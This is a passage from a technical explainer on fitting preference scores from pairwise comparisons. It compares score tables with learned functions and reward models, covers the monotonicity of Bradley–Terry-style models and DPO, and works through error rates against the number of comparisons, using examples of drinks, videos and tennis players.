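One tendency of neural networks is to favour smooth functions. In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues trained networks on sums of waves with different frequencies, and the networks fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency waves were larger. The update rule shows how this can happen. If K is the correlation from the Gaussian process example and a batch of tastings pushes A up and C down by equal amounts, the gap between them grows 39% as fast as it would in a table. If the tastings instead push B down and both its neighbours up, the gap between B and the others grows only 2.5% as fast as in a table. A steady trend therefore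 initially grows about 15 times faster than a zigzag.

This bias is useful when comparisons contain random mistakes, because the mistakes rarely form a trend and a network whose training is stopped early will have learned few of them. It is a handicap when small changes in the features matter a great deal, as when one wrong sign makes a proof worthless.

Sun and colleagues prove that a network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows, provided that the true utility is a smooth function of the embedding and training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound on the error shrinks as n^(−s/(s + d)), where d is the number of features and s is larger for smoother utilities. If s = 2, doubling the comparisons cuts the bound by about 37% with one feature, but by only about 0.03% with an embedding of 4,096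 numbers. Smoothness alone therefore can't explain why reward models built on large embeddings work. Presumably people's preferences depend on far fewer aspects of an answer than there are numbers in the embedding.

Designers can also build assumptions into a network by making weights equal or removing them. Because the same network scores both items in a comparison, an item gets the same score whether it appears on the left or the right. Convolutional networks drop the links between distant parts of a picture and reuse one set of weights across all of it, so what they learn about an edge in one corner applies in the others.

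*Neural Utility Functions* takes its assumptions from economics. Economists often assume that utility is quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of them. For a single feature such as sugar, this allows the score to rise to a peak and then fall, but not to fall and then rise. The paper shows that ordinary networks don't have this property. Its method trains a network's gradients to agree more closely with utility theory, and the modified networks recovered theoretical relationships between items better than ordinary ones did. Such a constraint would rule out some strange curves for the drinks, but it wouldn't determine how much sugar is too much.

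For text, the most important assumptions usually come from pretraining. A language model trained to predict large amounts of text turns a question and an answer into a hidden representation, a list of numbers that can serve as the features. The usual reward model computes the score as a linear function of these numbers. If training adjusts only this linear function, K is the inner product of two hidden representations, and a comparison changes the scores of other answers according to how similar their representations are to those of the two answers compared.

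In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show that the way a model computes its score affects how well it scores new answers. They compared the usual design with an implicit reward model, which has no separate scoring step. Its score for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained language model to its probability before training. Both designs can use the same language model, comparisons and loss. The researchers trained both from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on paraphrased or translated answers. The implicit models were less robust to these changes, but they did as well as the usual design or better on mathematics and code.

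Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how training on one answer changes the scores of others. In the usual design, the effect on another answer depends mainly on its hidden representation. In an implicit model, it depends more on the particular tokens, the words and pieces of words that make up the text. Raising the score of one answer can therefore leave the score of a differently worded answer with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. They prove that in some settings the implicit model fails on tokens absent from training, much as a table fails on an untasted drink. They also prove that the usual design succeeds in those settings if the hidden representations are well structured.

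Razin and colleagues tested and rejected others' suggestion that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as judge them. Their test was a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, against 98.0% for the usual design, even though it never produced a correct route.

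Pretrained features can also carry unwanted regularities. If people preferred the longer answer in most training comparisons, a function that relies on length will fit those comparisons well but score padded answers too highly.

### Outside the training range

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces. If sugar is the only feature, the function's graph has a finite number of bends and is straight after the last one. Keyulu Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that trained ReLU networks tend to become nearly linear soon after they leave the range of the training data, whatever the shape of the true function.

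Fujii's invented creatures are a partial example of this. When all six stats of a Steel-type creature rose together from 70 to 80, 90 and 100, its score went from 6.15 to 6.99, 7.83 and 8.67, rising by 0.84 each time. If the same straight piece continued up to 200, a creature with all its stats at 200 would be favored over one with all its stats at 100 by more than 4,000 to 1. That is reasonable in a game where higher stats help. For sugar, a network that fits the tastings and has no bend above two spoonfuls must continue the line through B and A, so it gives E the same 0.9995 chance as the linear score. A network with a bend between B and A can fit the tastings equally well but continue past A at a different slope, which gives E a different chance.

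A network may also have bends above three spoonfuls that the tastings can't correct. In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit may switch on only above that level. Its output is zero for A, B and C, so it has no effect on the loss and training never adjusts it. For D and E, it adds a slope left over from the random starting weights. Training several networks from different starting weights can expose this, because their scores for E will differ. If the scores are similar, they may still be wrong, because the networks may all be continuing the same straight line. Units that level off for large inputs, such as hyperbolic tangent units, eventually make the score flat instead, but the tastings provide no more evidence for a flat score than for a sloped one.

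How much tasting E helps depends on the model. Suppose A beats E in all four tastings. E is so far from the other drinks that these results strongly affect a linear score, changing the best weight from 1.10 to about −0.32. The model now predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time, although A won three of their four tastings. A ReLU network can fit all twelve results by bending somewhere between three and ten spoonfuls, but the tastings still don't determine where the bend should be, and D's score depends on it.

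## Adding a score for each item to a shared function

A function with shared parameters can score drinks that nobody has tasted, but it can also lower a drink's score because the drink won a comparison. Fageot and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear score and three items. Item a has features (1, 0), b has (2, 0) and c has (0, 1). Suppose a beats b when all the scores are zero. By the update rule from the previous section, a's score changes in proportion to K(a, a) − K(a, b), which is 1 − 2 = −1. With a step size of 0.1, a falls by 0.05, b falls by 0.10 and c stays at zero. The model now correctly ranks a above b, but it also ranks a below c, even though a won its only comparison and c has not been compared with anything.

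This happens because b has more of the first feature than a does. A linear score can put a above b only by giving that feature a negative weight, which also lowers a's score because a has some of the feature too. The model is linear, so the complexity of neural networks isn't the cause.

Whether the result is a mistake depends on what the features leave out. Suppose the first feature counts pinches of salt and the second counts slices of lemon. Someone who prefers one pinch of salt to two probably dislikes salt, so lowering the scores of both salty drinks is sensible. But the person may have chosen a because of its mint, which the features don't record. The model then lowers a's score because of its salt when it should have raised it because of its mint. A table would raise a's score, because it has a separate number for a. A combined model scores each item by adding such a number to the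 output of the shared function.

### Monotonicity

Fageot and colleagues call a learning method monotone if a change to the data in an item's favour never lowers that item's fitted score. The change can be a new comparison that the item wins outright, or an existing comparison altered to favour it more. The definition compares the complete fits before and after the change, so showing that a single training step doesn't lower the item's score is not enough to show that a method is monotone.

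The word "outright" matters when people can say how strongly they prefer one item. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) covers such answers. If an answer r can be anything from −1 (b is far better) to 1 (a is far better), its probability is proportional to

f(r) · exp(r(u(a) − u(b))),

where f is the distribution of answers for two equally good items. With −1 and 1 as the only possible answers, this becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A mild preference for a can narrow a's lead, as Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, show. The lead grows only if the answer is stronger than the model expected. For example, if f is uniform and a leads by 2, the expected answer is 0.54, so an answer of 0.3 in a's favour shrinks the lead. Chess players lose Elo points in the same way when they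 draw with a much weaker opponent.

Generalized Bradley–Terry tables with a normal prior are monotone for every f and every width of the prior, but linear scores often aren't. With one feature, a linear score is monotone only if the feature takes at most one positive value and one negative value across all the items, besides zero. A linear score in sugar therefore can't be monotone for our five drinks, which all have different amounts. Measuring sugar from another starting point only changes which wins lower the winner's score. If B's two spoonfuls count as zero, a win over B raises A's score, but a win over D lowers it.

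Someone who honestly reports that one video is better than another, and then sees the better video's score drop, has reason to distrust the system. Fageot and colleagues expect some people to ask for their data to be removed and others to answer tactically. Voting systems can have the same defect. Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate can lose because some voters ranked that candidate higher.

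Monotonicity doesn't protect a system from manipulation, though, and even guarantees that falsely reporting a win for an item won't hurt that item. A separate guarantee limits the effect of such a report. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* proves that one comparison can change a table's scores only by a bounded amount if the possible answers are bounded. *The Benefits of Diversity* extends the bound to linear scores, where it grows with the size of the features and the variance of the prior, so it is loose when the prior is weak.

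### What holds for neural networks

Many deployed models, including language models trained on comparisons, lack the guarantee of monotonicity. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models, with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train the implicit reward models described in the previous section. They measured the scores of the preferred and rejected answers before and after each training step. The preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose. Models already trained to follow instructions seemed to show these changes more often, but the researchers call this pattern far from robust. They measured only the effects of single steps, so the results don't show how often the final scores would violate monotonicity.

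Bareilles and colleagues prove a weaker property, local pairwise monotonicity, for a broad class of models that includes DPO. If we add a win for a over b with a very small weight, a's lead over b doesn't shrink. The update rule shows why for a single training step. Subtracting the change in b's score from the change in a's gives

change in a's lead = η(1 − p)[K(a, a) − 2K(a, b) + K(b, b)].

The bracket is the squared length of ∇u(a) − ∇u(b), so it can't be negative. In the first example it is 1 − 4 + 4 = 1, and a's score rose by 0.05 relative to b's even though both fell.

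The theorem itself concerns the refitted model. If the new comparison has weight ε, then a's lead grows by approximately

ε(1 − p) gᵀH⁻¹g,

where g is ∇u(a) − ∇u(b) and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The proof assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around the fitted parameters, which makes this quantity positive whenever g isn't zero. Large networks often have directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss, and the theorem doesn't cover those cases. For linear scores with a normal prior, the loss is convex and the guarantee also holds for comparisons with full weight.

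Item a's score can rise relative to b's while falling relative to every other item's. In a language model, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so if the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, some third answer must become more likely, even though nobody chose it in a comparison.

Bareilles and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for the preferred answer's own score to rise. In a matrix with a row and a column for every possible answer, the largest entry in each row must lie on the diagonal. They consider this highly unlikely for language models because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. Failing the condition doesn't prove that scores will fall, however, since it is only a sufficient one.

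### Features that preserve monotonicity

Fageot and colleagues looked for features that would let a linear score generalise and remain monotone. Their model consists of a linear score with a normal prior on its weights, the generalized Bradley–Terry loss, and the penalty from the previous section that pulls the scores of similar items together. They call it a linear model with a diffusion prior because the penalty acts like heat flowing between objects in contact.

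The proof that tables are monotone uses the same analogy, in which each item is a block of metal and its score is the block's temperature. Metal rods join every pair that somebody compared and every pair marked as similar. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a rod between compared items conducts heat in proportion to the number of comparisons times p(1 − p). The prior makes every block leak heat into surroundings at temperature zero. A new win for a over b is a heat pump that moves heat from b to a.

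Some of the heat flows back through the rods, and b's cooling spreads to its neighbours, which may include a. To show that a still can't end up colder, let G(a, b) be the rise in a's temperature per unit of heat added to b. Moving one unit from b to a then changes a's temperature by G(a, a) − G(a, b).

G(a, b) is proportional to the probability that a particle starting at b disappears at a, if the particle moves along the rods at random and may disappear into the surroundings at any block. The particle must reach a before it can disappear there, and once it does, its chance of disappearing there is the same as if it had started at a. The probability from b therefore can't exceed the probability from a, so G(a, a) is at least as large as G(a, b). If we turn the pump up gradually from zero to full strength, a never cools, so its score can't be lower at the end.

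For a linear score, the features also affect how heat spreads. Fageot and colleagues call the features a diffusion embedding if this spread still behaves like heat in a physical network. The test is to add a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the matrix of values K(a, b) for all pairs, then invert the result. For every positive λ, the inverse must have no positive entries off the diagonal, and each diagonal entry must be larger than the combined size of the others in its row. They prove that a linear model with a diffusion embedding is monotone, whatever the answer distribution f, the width of the prior or the similarity links.

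The features of a and b from the first example fail the condition when λ is below 1. Their matrix, with λ added to the diagonal, has rows (1 + λ, 2) and (2, 4 + λ). Its inverse has rows (4 + λ, −2) and (−2, 1 + λ), both divided by λ² + 5λ. In the second row, 1 + λ is smaller than 2 for these values of λ. In a physical heat system, b would then have to draw more heat from its surroundings the hotter it became.

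### A score for the channel and a score for the video

The channel code in the previous section gave all videos on a channel the same score, so a comparison between two of them taught the model nothing. Fageot and colleagues consider a version with an extra number for each video:

u(a) = γ(channel of a) + s · α(a).

Here γ is the channel's score, α(a) is the video's own number, and s controls how far videos can differ from their channel. K is now 1 + s² for a video with itself, 1 for two videos on the same channel, and 0 for videos on different channels.

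Suppose s = 0.5, all scores are zero and the step size is 0.1. If a video beats one from another channel, its score rises by 0.0625 and the scores of the other videos on its channel rise by 0.05. If it beats a video on its own channel, its score rises by 0.0125, the loser's falls by the same amount and the scores of the channel's other videos don't change. A new video on a known channel starts at the channel's score. Fageot and colleagues prove that these features form a diffusion embedding for any s, so the model can score new videos and is still monotone.

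Items can belong to overlapping groups, as when the features code both the channel and the topic of a video. Each code alone is a diffusion embedding, but the two together may not be. In a counterexample with five videos, the first three share a channel and the last three share a topic, so the third belongs to both groups. K is 2 for a video with itself and at most 1 for two different videos, so a single training step always raises the winner's score. But after a complete refit, strengthening the second video's result against the third can lower the second video's score. The third video's loss lowers its topic's score, which lowers the scores of the fourth and fifth videos. The rods connecting those two to the second video then pull the second video's score down too.

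Giving each item its own number, with a large enough scale s, fixes such failures. It adds s² to K(a, a) and nothing to K(a, b). In the first example, K(a, a) − K(a, b) becomes 1 + s² − 2, so a win over b no longer lowers a's score if s is at least 1. Fageot and colleagues prove that, for any features and any fixed set of comparisons, changing a result in an item's favor never lowers that item's score if s is large enough. How large s must be depends on which comparisons have been made, so a value that works now might fail after more arrive. A larger s also makes the model more like a table, with less of what it learns about one item carrying over to others.

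A diffusion embedding guarantees monotonicity, but a model without one may still be monotone. Experiments with randomly generated features measured how often a weaker sufficient condition holds. The condition was more likely to hold when there were more features than items. It rarely held when there were many more items than features, which is the usual reason for using a shared function. Adding a score for each item made the condition much more likely to hold. All of these results are for linear scores, and nobody has proved a comparable theorem for a neural network with item scores added.

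### A neural network with item scores

The same design is useful for a different reason when an item's circumstances change. A tennis player has some lasting ability, but also gets older, changes surface and has good and bad months. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, give player j in match e the score

u(j) + f(X(e, j)),

where u(j) is the player's own number, X(e, j) lists the player's features in that match and f is a neural network shared by all players. If f is zero everywhere, this is a table. If every u(j) is zero, it is an ordinary learned function. The model extends an earlier one with a linear f, which Dong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates*, had developed.

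Luo and colleagues train both parts at once by gradient descent. Each step adjusts the network's weights and the numbers of the players in a batch of matches, then subtracts the average of all the players' numbers from each one. After training, they subtract f's average over the observed features from f. These subtractions fix the overall level of each part, which the comparisons don't determine.

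The network makes the loss non-convex, so training may stop at a fit that isn't the best. As with a table, a best fit with finite scores exists when a chain of wins leads from every player to every other. Limits on the size of the weights and of f's output keep the network's part finite.

### Separating the item's score from the shared function

Subtracting averages isn't enough to separate the items' own scores from the shared function if each item's features never change. Suppose the combined model for the drinks is u(drink) + f(sugar). It fits the tastings of A, B and C perfectly if u is 1.10, 0 and −1.10 for the three drinks and f is zero. It fits equally well if u is zero for every drink and f rises by 1.10 per spoonful. Any weighted average of these two solutions also fits equally well, because the loss depends only on the sum of u and f.

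The split makes no difference to the predictions for A, B and C, but it determines those for D. D has no tastings, so its own number is zero and its score comes entirely from f. With B at zero, D's score is 0 under the first split and 2.20 under the second.

Dong and colleagues prove that with fixed features and a linear f, fitting an ordinary table and then dividing each score into two parts gives the maximum-likelihood fit. The features therefore can't improve the fit for known items, and the prediction for a new item depends on how the scores are divided. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) requires the items' own numbers to be orthogonal to the features, so the features explain as much of the scores as a linear function can. For the drinks, this gives f all of the trend and D a score of 2.20. Other researchers assume that most items' own numbers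 are exactly zero or, like Fageot and colleagues, put a prior on them.

If an item's features change between comparisons, we can use the comparisons alone to separate the item's own score from the shared function's contribution. Dong and colleagues give the example of home advantage in sport. Suppose team j wins three-quarters of its home matches against team k and half of its matches at k's ground. The log odds of j winning are then 1.10 at home and 0 away. If j's ability exceeds k's by d and playing at home is worth v, then d + v = 1.10 and d − v = 0, so d and v are both 0.55. If j had always played at home, we would know only that d and v add up to 1.10.

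Identifying the linear effects of a modest number of features requires that the comparisons connect all the items and that no combination of the feature differences between opponents could also come from fixed item scores. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies cases such as horse racing, where there can be more features than comparisons, which makes this requirement fail. The paper assumes that at most d₀ features matter. The effects are then identifiable exactly when the requirement holds for every set of 2d₀ features, because two competing explanations with d₀ features each can involve up to 2d₀ different features in total.

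Luo and colleagues prove that u and f are identifiable under stronger assumptions. They assume that the comparison graph is connected, that f is continuous with an average of zero, and that the features in each comparison are independent draws that cover the whole range of possible values.

Real features often break the last assumption. Players' ages change from match to match, but the age difference between two players stays the same, so a straight-line effect of age in f adds the same amount to one player's lead every time they meet. The players' individual scores could absorb that amount, so age alone can separate only the curved part of its effect from ability. Luo and colleagues' tennis data also include height and handedness, which hardly change in an adult player, so the scores could largely absorb their effects too. This need not harm predictions about known players, but the first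 prediction for a new player depends on f alone.

### Loops that come from changing circumstances

Luo and colleagues also use age to show how a combined model can explain results that look like a preference loop. In their example, players a, b and c have abilities of 1, 0 and −1. The age effect f is 0 at age 20, rises to 3 at 25 and returns to 0 at 30.

| Match | First player's score | Second player's score | Chance that the first wins |
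|---|---|---|---|
| a (25) against b (25) | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0.73 |
| b (25) against c (20) | 0 + 3 = 3 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0.98 |
| c (25) against a (30) | −1 + 3 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.73 |

Suppose player a beats b, b beats c and, five years after the first match, c beats a. A table with one score per player can't make the winner the favourite in all three matches. The combined model can, because it lets a's score change with age. This age effect must be nonlinear. The age gap between two players never changes, so a linear effect would add a constant to one player's lead over the other, which is equivalent to giving each player one fixed score.

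The loop disappears if we treat "a at 25" and "a at 30" as different items, because each player then has a single score at each age. A preference loop under identical conditions still requires a model that evaluates both items together, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. But when researchers pool comparisons made in different circumstances, such as Chatbot Arena's votes on many prompts, adding features of those circumstances may explain some of the apparent inconsistency.

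### How a new item acquires its own score

Luo and colleagues put no prior on the players' individual scores, so a newcomer who wins his first match has no finite best score, just as in a table without a prior. For the shared function to serve as a starting point that evidence gradually overrides, the model needs a prior that keeps each item's individual score near zero until results shift it.

Suppose a drink's score is a slope times its sugar, plus an item number specific to that drink. The slope has no penalty, and each item number has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. Fitting the original eight tastings gives a slope of 1.10 and leaves every item number at zero, so D starts with a 0.75 chance of beating A. Now suppose the person tastes D against A, loses interest in the extra sugar and in the long run likes the two drinks equally. The next table compares this model with a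 table of scores (σ = 10) and a linear score without item numbers. Each row comes from refitting all the scores to the original and new tastings.

| D's record against A | Table: chance that D beats A | Linear score | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tastings | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 loss | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 2 wins, 2 losses | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 10 wins, 10 losses | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
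| 50 wins, 50 losses | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The table gives no useful prediction at first and changes too much after a single loss, but it matches the record as soon as the record is balanced. The linear score approaches the right answer slowly, and its prediction for A against B gets worse as it does. D has one spoonful more than A, and A has one more than B, so a linear score must give D the same odds against A as it gives A against B. After 100 tastings of D, it gives A only a 0.52 chance of beating B, although A won three of their four tastings. The combined model gives A a 0.72 chance. With B's score set to zero, D's score in the combined model falls from 2.20 before any tastings to 0.98 after 100, almost level with A's 0.97.

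The second row also shows a milder form of the fault described at the start of this section. Although A has just beaten D, its chance of beating B falls from 0.75 to 0.67 under the linear score and to 0.71 in the combined model. In both models, A's win counts as evidence against sugar, and A has more sugar than B. The drop is smaller in the combined model because the drinks' own numbers account for part of the unexpected result.

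Widening the prior on those numbers would shrink it further. With a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, A's chance of beating B stays at 0.75, but D's single loss cuts its chance of beating A from 0.75 to 0.02, as abruptly as in a table. With a standard deviation close to zero, the combined model behaves like the linear score. A sensible standard deviation depends on how much items with similar features differ. Three drinks whose scores happen to lie on a straight line provide almost no evidence about that, but thousands of videos on hundreds of channels can provide a good estimate.

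## How many comparisons each needs

Collecting comparisons takes time and money, so the choice between a table and a learned function depends partly on how many each needs. The number is easiest to work out for a table when people never contradict themselves, because filling the table then amounts to sorting a list.

### Sorting without mistakes

Kirchner's post gives 3,000 as the number of comparisons needed to sort 1,000 outcomes. That is 1,000 times the base-10 logarithm of 1,000, but the logarithm should be to base 2 because a comparison has two possible answers. There are 1,000! possible orders of 1,000 outcomes, and k answers can distinguish at most 2^k orders, so a sorting method needs at least log₂(1,000!) comparisons, or about 8,530. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977. For 100,000 outcomes, the minimum is about 1.52 million, three times what the base-10 formula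 gives.

Adding one item to a sorted list of 1,000 takes at most ten more comparisons. The first compares the new item with the one in the middle of the list, and each answer halves the number of places where the new item could belong.

A learned function can need far fewer comparisons, because it can't produce most of the possible orders. If someone's score is linear in sugar, only two orders of 1,000 drinks are possible, from least sweet to sweetest or the reverse, and one comparison shows which is right. With two features, the order depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and each pair of drinks splits the circle of possible directions in half. The 499,500 pairs create at most 999,000 sectors, each with its own order, so 20 well-chosen comparisons are enough. With ten features, the same counting argument gives a minimum of about 153. These counts assume that the score is linear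 in known features, and if it isn't, more comparisons won't make the order right.

### The error in a table

When people do contradict themselves, one could repeat each question and take the majority answer. If the better item wins 75% of the time, 19 repetitions give the right majority 99% of the time. If it wins 51% of the time, that takes about 13,500 repetitions. Finding the exact order would therefore use most of the comparisons on pairs that hardly differ, so statisticians usually aim for scores with small errors instead.

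Suppose two items meet m times and one of them wins with probability p. The standard error of the estimated gap between their scores is about 1/√(m·p(1 − p)). For drinks A and B, with four tastings and p = 0.75, the standard error is 1.15, larger than the gap of 1.10. The formula is rough for so few tastings, but it shows that they reveal little about the size of the gap.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the error grows for a whole table. With n items and N comparisons, the typical error in the gaps between compared items is of order

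√(n/N).

More precisely, this error is the square root of the average squared error, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, and no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of items takes twice as many to keep the error the same.

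If all the items are equally good, the constant in front of the square root is close to 2. For 100 items and 10,000 comparisons, the typical error is then about 0.2, which shifts a predicted probability near one half by about 5 percentage points. The same accuracy for 1,000 items takes about 100,000 comparisons, many more than sorting them would take if the comparisons had no noise. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million votes on 130 chatbots in Chatbot Arena, for which the formula gives an error below 0.02.

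The constant gets worse as the scores spread out. If one item nearly always beats another, the results show that the gap between their scores is large, but little about how large. When one item wins with probability 0.99, a comparison gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about the gap as when each item is equally likely to win. Shah and colleagues therefore assume a known limit on the size of the scores, and they prove that the worst-case error is unbounded without one.

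Asking people to pick the best of a small fixed number of items, or to rate each item numerically, changes the constant but not how the error depends on n and N. The best kind of question therefore depends on how noisy people's answers to each kind are.

### Which pairs were compared

The rate √(n/N) describes the error in the estimated utility gap between items that people compared directly. For other pairs, the error depends on the shape of the comparison graph. The next table gives the standard error of the gap between two items under four ways of allocating 9,900 comparisons among 100 equally good items.

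| Design | Smallest error for any pair | Largest error for any pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair compared twice (complete graph) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One reference item compared 100 times with each of the others (star) | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Two groups of 50, all pairs within each group and one pair between them, about 4 times each (barbell) | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Each item compared 100 times with the next (chain) | 0.20 | 1.99 |

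In the chain, 99 independent errors of 0.20 accumulate between the first item and the last. Their total grows with the square root of the number of links, so it is about 2. An error of 2 gives one of two equally good items a predicted 88% chance of winning. The chain would need about 34 times as many comparisons to match the complete graph's average squared error per item.

Shah and colleagues describe this effect with the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per item. Each diagonal entry is the fraction of comparisons that involve that item, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the fraction that compare the two corresponding items. The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding the same amount to every score changes no gap. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, measures how well the comparisons reveal the pattern of score errors that is otherwise hardest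 to detect. In the chain, those errors change gradually from one end to the other, so they barely affect the gap between neighbours. If the graph is disconnected, as with the soups and drinks, λ₂ is also zero.

Their upper bound on the total squared error in the scores is proportional to n/(λ₂N). Since λ₂ can't exceed 2/(n − 1), the best possible total is of order n²/N, which the complete graph and the star both achieve. For the chain and the barbell, the worst-case total is between n³/N and n⁴/N. In simulations that generated the true scores in six ways, some designed to be as hard as possible for a particular graph, the error was lowest for the complete graph and the star and highest for the barbell and the chain.

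With 1,000 items, the complete graph takes 499,500 comparisons to cover every pair even once. When only a few comparisons per item are possible, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a graph that links each item to only a few others but has no bottlenecks. The star also needs few comparisons, but it relies on a suitable reference item. If the reference is 3 points better than most of the others, each comparison with them gives less than a fifth of the information that a comparison between equal items would.

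Pairs drawn at random also avoid bottlenecks once there are enough of them. With fewer than about ½n ln n random pairs, or roughly 3,450 for 1,000 items, some items will probably not appear in any pair. Chen, Gao and Zhang showed in 2022 that a constant multiple of n log n random pairs is enough. Sun and colleagues later gave n log n as the theoretical minimum for random comparisons, but their statement that the best known methods need n log³ n conflicts with the 2022 result.

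### Errors for a particular pair

To judge whether to trust the gap between two items, a reader needs a bound on the error for that pair, not only a total over all the items. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, October 2026) bounds the error for every pair by treating the comparison graph as an electrical circuit, in which each comparison is a one-ohm resistor between two items. The effective resistance R(i, j) is the resistance one would measure between items i and j across the whole circuit.

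For the drinks, the four tastings of A against B act as four resistors in parallel, with a combined resistance of 1/4. The same holds for B and C. The path from A to C passes through both groups, so its resistance is 1/2. Errors grow with the square root of the resistance, so the standard error of 1.15 for A against B becomes 1.63 for A against C. If the person also tasted A against C four times, the resistance between A and C would fall to 1/6, and so would the resistance between A and B, even without more tastings of that pair. An extra comparison never raises the resistance between any two items.

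For large n, Han and colleagues prove that with high probability the error in the gap between i and j is, for all pairs at once, at most a constant times

√(R(i, j) log n) + (log n)²/λ₂,

where λ₂ now comes from the Laplacian of comparison counts, which is N times the Laplacian of fractions. The first term belongs to the pair, and the second depends on the whole graph. The theorem assumes that the range of scores is bounded and that λ₂ grows faster than (log n)². The chain of 100 items has a λ₂ of only about 0.1, so the bound tells us nothing useful about it.

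Earlier results of this kind required some balance in how often different items appear, or other conditions that are hard to check. Han and colleagues avoid both requirements. If each pair enters the data at random with at least some minimum probability, the errors shrink to zero as long as n times that minimum grows faster than (log n)². Some pairs can be far more likely to be compared than others, which is useful for real collections, where a few famous videos may attract most of the comparisons. Under a further condition, the error for a pair chosen in advance is approximately normal, which justifies an ordinary confidence interval for its gap.

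### The error in a learned function

The number of items doesn't appear in the corresponding rate for a learned function. If the true score is a function of d features with smoothness β, the typical error is of order

N^(−β/(2β + d)).

The smoothness β describes how abruptly the score can change. With β = 1, the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the features, so its slope is limited. With β = 2, the slope can change only at a limited rate, which rules out sharp corners. Values below 1 allow steeper changes, such as those of a square root near zero.

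We can derive the rate by treating the learned function as a table. If every feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, dividing the feature space into cells of width h gives h^(−d) cells. If β is at most 1, the true score varies by roughly h^β within a cell, so giving every item in a cell the same score causes an error of that size. Estimating one score per cell is the same task as filling a table with h^(−d) items, which adds an error of √(h^(−d)/N). Narrower cells reduce the first error but increase the second. The two are equal when h = N^(−1/(2β + d)), and both are then N^(−β/(2β + d)). For smoother functions, a polynomial in each cell replaces the single score.

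With N = 10,000, β = 1 and two features, there are 100 cells, each 0.1 wide, and the error is about 0.1. The number of cells of a given width grows exponentially with the number of features. Halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons with two features and 1,024 times as many with eight. Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method of estimating an arbitrary smooth function from noisy data can improve on this rate in the worst case, because smoothness alone rules out too few functions. This limit also applies to neural networks, even though they don't divide the space into cells.

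### What the theorems about networks assume

Sun and colleagues' 2024 theorem has a slightly different exponent. The smoothness s in the version given earlier equals (1 + α)β, where α describes the regularity of the choice probabilities. The theorem bounds a measure of error in the probabilities that behaves like a squared error, so the error in the scores shrinks like its square root. If α = 1, the error in the scores again shrinks at the rate N^(−β/(2β + d)), apart from logarithmic factors.

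Besides smoothness and successful training, the theorem assumes that the embedding is known in advance and contains everything the true score depends on. Even then, the guarantee for scores covers a large part of the embedding space but not all of it, and it weakens as choice probabilities approach 0 or 1. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers whose scores are fairly close.

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) assumes a fixed, finite list of possible answers, each with a score that is a bounded, β-smooth function of the prompt. It also requires λ₂ for the comparison graph of the answers to stay above some positive number, so the graph must still be connected when a network is used. Its bound on the *squared* error is N^(−β/(2β + d)) up to logarithmic factors, which is weaker than the rate in the previous subsection.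 With 10,000 comparisons, β = 1 and two features, this bound gives an error of about 0.32, while the earlier rate gives 0.1.

They also bound the regret, which is how much true score someone loses on average by choosing the answer with the highest learned score. In general, the bound is proportional to the cube root of the squared error, so the squared error has to fall by a factor of eight to halve the bound. If the best answer usually wins clearly, the bound falls faster, and in the limit of perfectly clear preferences it is proportional to the squared error.

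In their simulations, with ten features, two possible answers and 16,384 training comparisons, regret fell and then rose again as the networks grew wider and deeper. A broad range of sizes did almost equally well, so the size doesn't have to match the unknown smoothness exactly. In a second experiment, regret rose as a larger share of the comparisons was made ambiguous, with choice probabilities drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.6.

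For the combined model of the previous section, Luo and colleagues prove a bound that adds the two rates, N^(−β/(2β + d)) + √(n/N), again up to logarithmic factors. The bound applies to both the item numbers and the shared function, so the slower rate limits both. It requires the changing features needed to separate the two parts, and a random comparison graph somewhat denser than is needed for connectivity. It applies only to the best possible fit, which training may not find.

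### When the table's bound is smaller

Ignoring constants, the table has the smaller bound when √(n/N) is less than N^(−β/(2β + d)), which means when

n < N^(d/(2β + d)).

The right-hand side is the number of cells in the derivation above. A table does better if it has fewer items than the learned function has cells. With 10,000 comparisons and β = 1, the crossover depends on the number of features as follows.

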